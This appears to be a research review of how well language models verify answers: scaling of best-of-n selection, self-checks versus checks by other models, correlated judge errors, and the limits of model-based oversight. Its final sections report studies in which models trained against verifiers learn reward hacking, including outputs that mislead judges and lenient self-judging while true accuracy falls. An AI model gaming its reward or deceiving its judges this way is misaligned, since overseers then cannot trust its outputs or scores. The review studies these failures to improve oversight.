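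Montgomery and colleagues' results look more like the 5% column. When they selected the candidate with the highest score from their small trained verifier, accuracy on AIME soon stopped improving and then fell as the pool grew. They attribute this to a long tail of wrong candidates with high scores. Combining the scores with voting kept accuracy 2.2 to 5.6 points above voting alone, for pools of 2 to 128 candidates.

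More detailed checks may help keep wrong answers from being ranked highest. *FineVerify* (2026) tested agents that search for information over many steps. With methods that gave each candidate one overall score, accuracy improved at first as candidates were added, then levelled off or rose slowly. Checking candidates against smaller sub-questions, with evidence for each, raised accuracy from 49.5% with one candidate to 70.0% with 16. Some of that gain must come from higher Pass@k, so it doesn't measure implicit scaling alone.

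### A harder test: discarding unfinished solutions

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used verifiers to guide the writing of solutions. At each step, a verifier scored a set of partial solutions, and the search continued only from the few that scored highest. They measured how often at least one finished solution was correct and compared this with ordinary repeated sampling.

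Guidance helped when the search was small but hurt when it was large. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, search guided by a verifier that scored individual steps was over 20 points ahead of ordinary sampling with one finished solution, but about 5 points behind with 32. On MATH, with a verifier that estimated the chance of eventual success, ordinary sampling caught up at 4 solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32. With the same verifier and one of the models, guided search at 32 solutions was 3 points behind on the easiest MATH problems and 24 behind on the hardest.

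In 77–89% of failed searches with this verifier, depending on the setting, the search had a usable partial solution at some step and discarded it. Yu and colleagues also found that giving the verifier more partial solutions to choose from at the first step improved its selection only slightly, and sometimes made it worse, even though more questions then had a usable partial solution.

This is only indirect evidence against implicit scaling. A partial solution has no final answer to check, and discarding it also removes every solution that could have followed from it. Zhao and colleagues' method, by contrast, judges complete answers and needs to find only one that is good.

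### Why the results might differ

The studies used very different models and verifiers:

| Study | Candidates from | Verifier | Tasks | Largest pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same model, 50 written checks each | Mathematics, puzzles | 200 |
| Shi and Jin | 32B reasoning model | Trained model, up to 64 written checks each | AIME 2025 | 256 |
| Buvanesh and colleagues (V1) | GPT-OSS-20B | Same model, comparisons in pairs | Mathematics, code | 128 |
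| Montgomery and colleagues | 32B reasoning model | Trained 1.5B model, one score each | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 128 |
| Yu and colleagues | Two 7B models | Trained 7B models scoring partial solutions | School and competition mathematics | 32 finished solutions |

The verifier probably accounts for much of the difference. Fifty long checks by a large model should rank a wrong answer first less often than a single score from a small model would. The choice of questions matters too. Zhao and colleagues excluded those that voting already solves, whereas Buvanesh and colleagues included all of them. On easy questions, selection is nearly perfect even with a small pool, so a larger pool can't improve it much.

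It is hard to predict from a small trial whether sampling more answers will keep helping, because the result depends on rare answers with extreme scores. Iyengar tried to forecast how well choosing the top-scoring attempt would work on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, with up to 16 attempts per task. Replacing the observed extremes of the score distribution with those of a normal curve moved the forecast from 5 points too high to 7 points too low.

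## How far can a model check its own answers, and what follows for oversight?

Gemini 1.5 Pro verified its own candidate answers fairly well, but only with elaborate prompts and dozens of checks. Zhao and colleagues also tested how well models verify answers when simply asked to. They hand-picked questions left over from their search runs, each with one correct and one wrong answer from Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one web-of-lies puzzle, the wrong answer relies on a statement that isn't in the question, so rereading the question would be enough to catch the error.

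In the scoring task, a model sees one candidate and judges whether it is correct. In the comparison task, it sees a correct and an incorrect candidate and must pick the correct one. The benchmark also has some "flawed" candidates, which reach the right final answer despite a fatal error in their reasoning. A verifier should reject these, whereas only the final answer counted in the search itself.

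| Model | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates rejected | Flawed candidates rejected | Comparison | Comparison, vote of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 22.2% | 43.2% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 33.3% | 56.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 60% | 58% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 53.3% | 80% | 89.1% |
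| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 92% |

All five models are long out of date. GPT-4o accepted 76.5% of the correct candidates but also 69% of the wrong ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that a candidate was correct. The entries are probably harder than average, since they are left over from a search that had already dealt with the easy cases. The flawed set also appears to have only nine cases, since every score on it with five votes is a multiple of one ninth.

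Taking a vote over five checks improved o1-preview's comparisons and made GPT-4o's worse. Voting reinforces the verdict a model already tends to give, whether or not that verdict is correct.

### Self-checks and checks by other models

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to factual recall. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. This difference estimates how much accuracy would improve if a model kept sampling answers until the verifier accepted one.

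Suppose a model solves 60% of problems, and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. About 63% of the accepted answers are then correct, a gain of 3 points. If the verifier accepted only 20% of the wrong answers, the gain would be 27 points.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model of another family. For the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, self-checks added almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suspect these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A keyword count can't show whether the checks had any effect.

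Training for reasoning also made the Qwen models accept more of their own wrong answers, though it made them better at checking answers from other model families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

These results are compatible with the large gains from search in the original study. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an older model not trained in long reasoning, so its answers probably contained more errors that a separate check could catch. The original study also used up to 50 checks per candidate plus comparisons, whereas Lu and colleagues measured single verdicts. And search needs only its top-ranked candidate to be correct, while verifier gain depends on all the answers the verifier accepts. The results do cast doubt on Zhao and colleagues' prediction that self-verification should work better with more capable models.

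### What repetition cannot remove

Buvanesh and colleagues separated the errors that more checking removes from those it leaves in place. Take one wrong and one correct candidate for the same question, and let p be the probability that the wrong one scores at least as high. This error rate splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is squared bias and the second is variance. If the verifier orders a pair at random, p is 0.5 and each part is 0.25. If it gets the order wrong 95% of the time, squared bias is about 0.90 and variance is about 0.05. Averaging more scores for each candidate makes the order more consistent. This fixes pairs in which the correct candidate has the higher long-run score, but the verifier gets the other pairs wrong more often, so the error that remains is ranking bias.

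In tests with two small models on three sets of problems, bias made up 66–87% of the ranking error after 20 rounds of scoring. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that it would reach 91–99% with unlimited rounds. Such a high share is to be expected, because variance should shrink towards zero with enough averaging for almost any verifier. The amount of remaining error matters more. When Qwen3.5-4B judged its own answers, it still misranked 17% of pairs on HMMT mathematics problems and 23% on LiveCodeBench programming problems after 20 rounds. The same pattern explains Gemini 3.1 Pro's 9-point shortfall on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where bias levelled off while variance kept falling.

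In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) also got modest returns from repeated checks. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of successful and failed attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. Going from one check to 16 raised the share of pairs in which the model ranked the successful attempt higher from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria raised it to 78.3%.

One HMMT problem shows how a verifier can be consistently wrong. The task is to find the smallest possible value of xyz, given three equations in positive numbers. Two solutions fit, with products of 576 and 1/576, so the correct answer is 1/576. Of 128 candidates from GPT-OSS-20B, 67 answered 576 because they assumed without reason that all three numbers exceed 1. When the same model rated one of these wrong candidates by itself 20 times, it gave 10 out of 10 in 19 of the ratings, for an average of 9.95. When it rated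 the candidate in random groups of four, the average fell to 2.60.

The candidate got a 1 or a 2 in 17 of the 20 groups (85%). By chance, about 86% of such groups would include at least one candidate with a different answer. The similar percentages suggest that the disagreement exposed the error, although one candidate is weak evidence.

### Using a different judge

Using a different model as the judge can reduce ranking bias. Buvanesh and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-4B's candidate answers but had GPT-OSS-20B judge them. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench. Some of this gain comes from using a more capable judge, since judging with Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family as Qwen3.5-4B, also improved results.

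Gemma-4-E4B is a fairer test of the effect of using a different judge, separate from a better one, because it had about the same bias as Qwen3.5-4B on LiveCodeBench. The two judges disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and each was right on roughly half of those. Equally good judges can therefore have different weaknesses, which is necessary for a second opinion to help.

Different models also make many of the same errors when judging answers. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight model judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 questions and accepted 51% of them on average. If the judges' errors were independent, at least six of the eight would accept the same wrong answer only about 15% of the time, but they did so a third of the time.

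Using the majority verdict of nine calls instead of a single call raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. The accuracy of the final choice barely changed. On GPQA's science questions, where judges' errors overlapped less, using nine calls raised accuracy by as much as 4.8 points. Iyengar shows that extra calls lower the best achievable accuracy on a question when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances.

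As models improve, it may get harder to find a judge that makes different mistakes from the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate, come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow.

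### Do models favour their own answers?

A model acting as judge might also rate an answer highly because the answer is its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions with known answers. When Qwen2.5-72B got a MATH problem wrong and another model got it right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. But most of its preference for its own answers was justified. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen chose its own, it was right about 97% of the time.

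Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control that earlier work lacked by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often chose that answer too, which accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. Some models still showed a smaller preference for their own answers.

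The problem is mostly that a model that fails a question is also bad at judging anyone's answer to it. An outside judge that is weak on the same questions would do little better.

Hiding the author's name may not remove a model's remaining preference for its own answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models judged choices from a shared list, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the author was hidden, and false authorship labels shifted the scores. With full medical answers, however, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding names removed only about 8% of the bias.

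A model's preference for its own answers matters little in the original search if it applies equally to every candidate. The same model wrote them all, so raising every score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. The preference does matter when a verifier has to approve or reject a single answer.

### Can training make a better verifier?

Zhao and colleagues expected standard training methods to fix poor verification. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, using an answer key for both. They then tested how accurately each version judged another model's solutions:

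| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to verify helped all three models, while training to solve did not reliably help. But the two kinds of training gave nearly the same result for the largest model, so the advantage of training to verify may not carry over to large models.

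The better verdicts had a small effect on selection. For the 1.5B model, adding its own verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4%. On one of the other three tests, adding them made no difference, whereas before verification training it had lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

A model can also get better at judging its own work as part of wider training. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent learned household and shopping tasks while flagging its own bad steps. The accuracy of those flags rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over 50 training steps. The flags had a small weight in the reward, which came mainly from whether the agent completed the task.

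### Choosing an answer and approving one

Using a model to oversee another model is harder than using it to choose among candidate answers. Selection needs only a relative ranking, so a verifier can be far too lenient and still pick the right answer. For example, the highest-scoring wrong answer to AIME Problem 11 passed 76% of its checks. An overseer who saw only that answer and approved anything that passed most of its checks would have approved it.

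The error rates of the original verifier on hard MATH questions were 14% false rejection and 17% false acceptance. The table applies them to 1,000 outputs:

| Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs that pass | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flagged outputs that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 85 | 70 | 86% |
| 50 | 8.5 | 133 | 24% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 139 | 6% |

If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, about 8 of the wrong ones pass the check. The check is useful because it cuts the share of errors among approved outputs from 5% to about 1%. But someone has to review about 175 flagged outputs to find 41 or 42 errors, or 24% of those flagged. As the overseen model gets better, a larger share of the flags are false alarms, which makes it tempting to stop reviewing them.

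A second check would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first check's, because only one or two of the 50 wrong outputs would then pass both. But if the two verifiers share weak spots, most of the 8 wrong outputs that passed the first check could also pass the second. Iyengar's results on MATH-500 suggest that verifiers' weak spots do overlap considerably.

An overseer with only one answer to check can sometimes get a second for comparison by having another model attempt the same task. The HMMT example suggests that comparing answers can expose an error that 20 separate checks missed. However, this takes about as much work as doing the task again, and it still misses errors that both models make.

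### When a model trains against its verifier

The 14% and 17% also come from the errors of a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, that had not been trained to satisfy this particular verifier, so the verifier could catch many of them. Training a model on a verifier's approval changes which errors it makes.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Training can raise the score by making answers better or by producing answers that the judge overrates. Scoring each answer repeatedly doesn't prevent the latter, because the bias remains.

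The risk is greatest when a model trains on its own verdicts, because it can then earn more reward by becoming a more lenient judge. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) observed this in a model learning to follow instructions. Its accuracy on IFEval, a test that simple rules can grade, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps while its measured reward rose. Adding labelled examples and a penalty for approving everything made the training more stable.

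Self-judged training sometimes works. *RLSR* (2025) reports results close to those of formal checking on number puzzles and integration problems. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on imperfect verifiers, found that with large training sets, every reward a model generated for itself eventually led to collapse. This happened by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

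A separate judge can also fail, even when it has the correct answers. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics problems using scores from a small judge that had the answers. The scores it gave rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early. Limiting how training changed the model prevented the worst of this failure.

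All these studies could detect the failure because they had an independent measure of success. Tasks such as writing a research plan have no answer key, so an overseer can't directly measure the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, or see that accuracy is falling while the reward rises.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using ratings from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained smaller judges to match those ratings, then trained other models against the judges. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, their scores for the trained models rose while the larger model's ratings fell. When the judges reasoned first, the larger model's ratings rose too, but largely because the trained models had learned to produce outputs that misled it. The same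 outputs also misled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. The two kinds of judge had performed much more similarly on a fixed set of answers, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning of these problems.

Some outside checking can help a lot. *Checking the Checkers* describes one study in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. In another, a formal proof checker tested only the majority answer, and training worked almost as well as with the full answer key (an average of 35.40 against 35.56 over nine benchmarks). Both methods require some problems whose answers a person or a tool can confirm.
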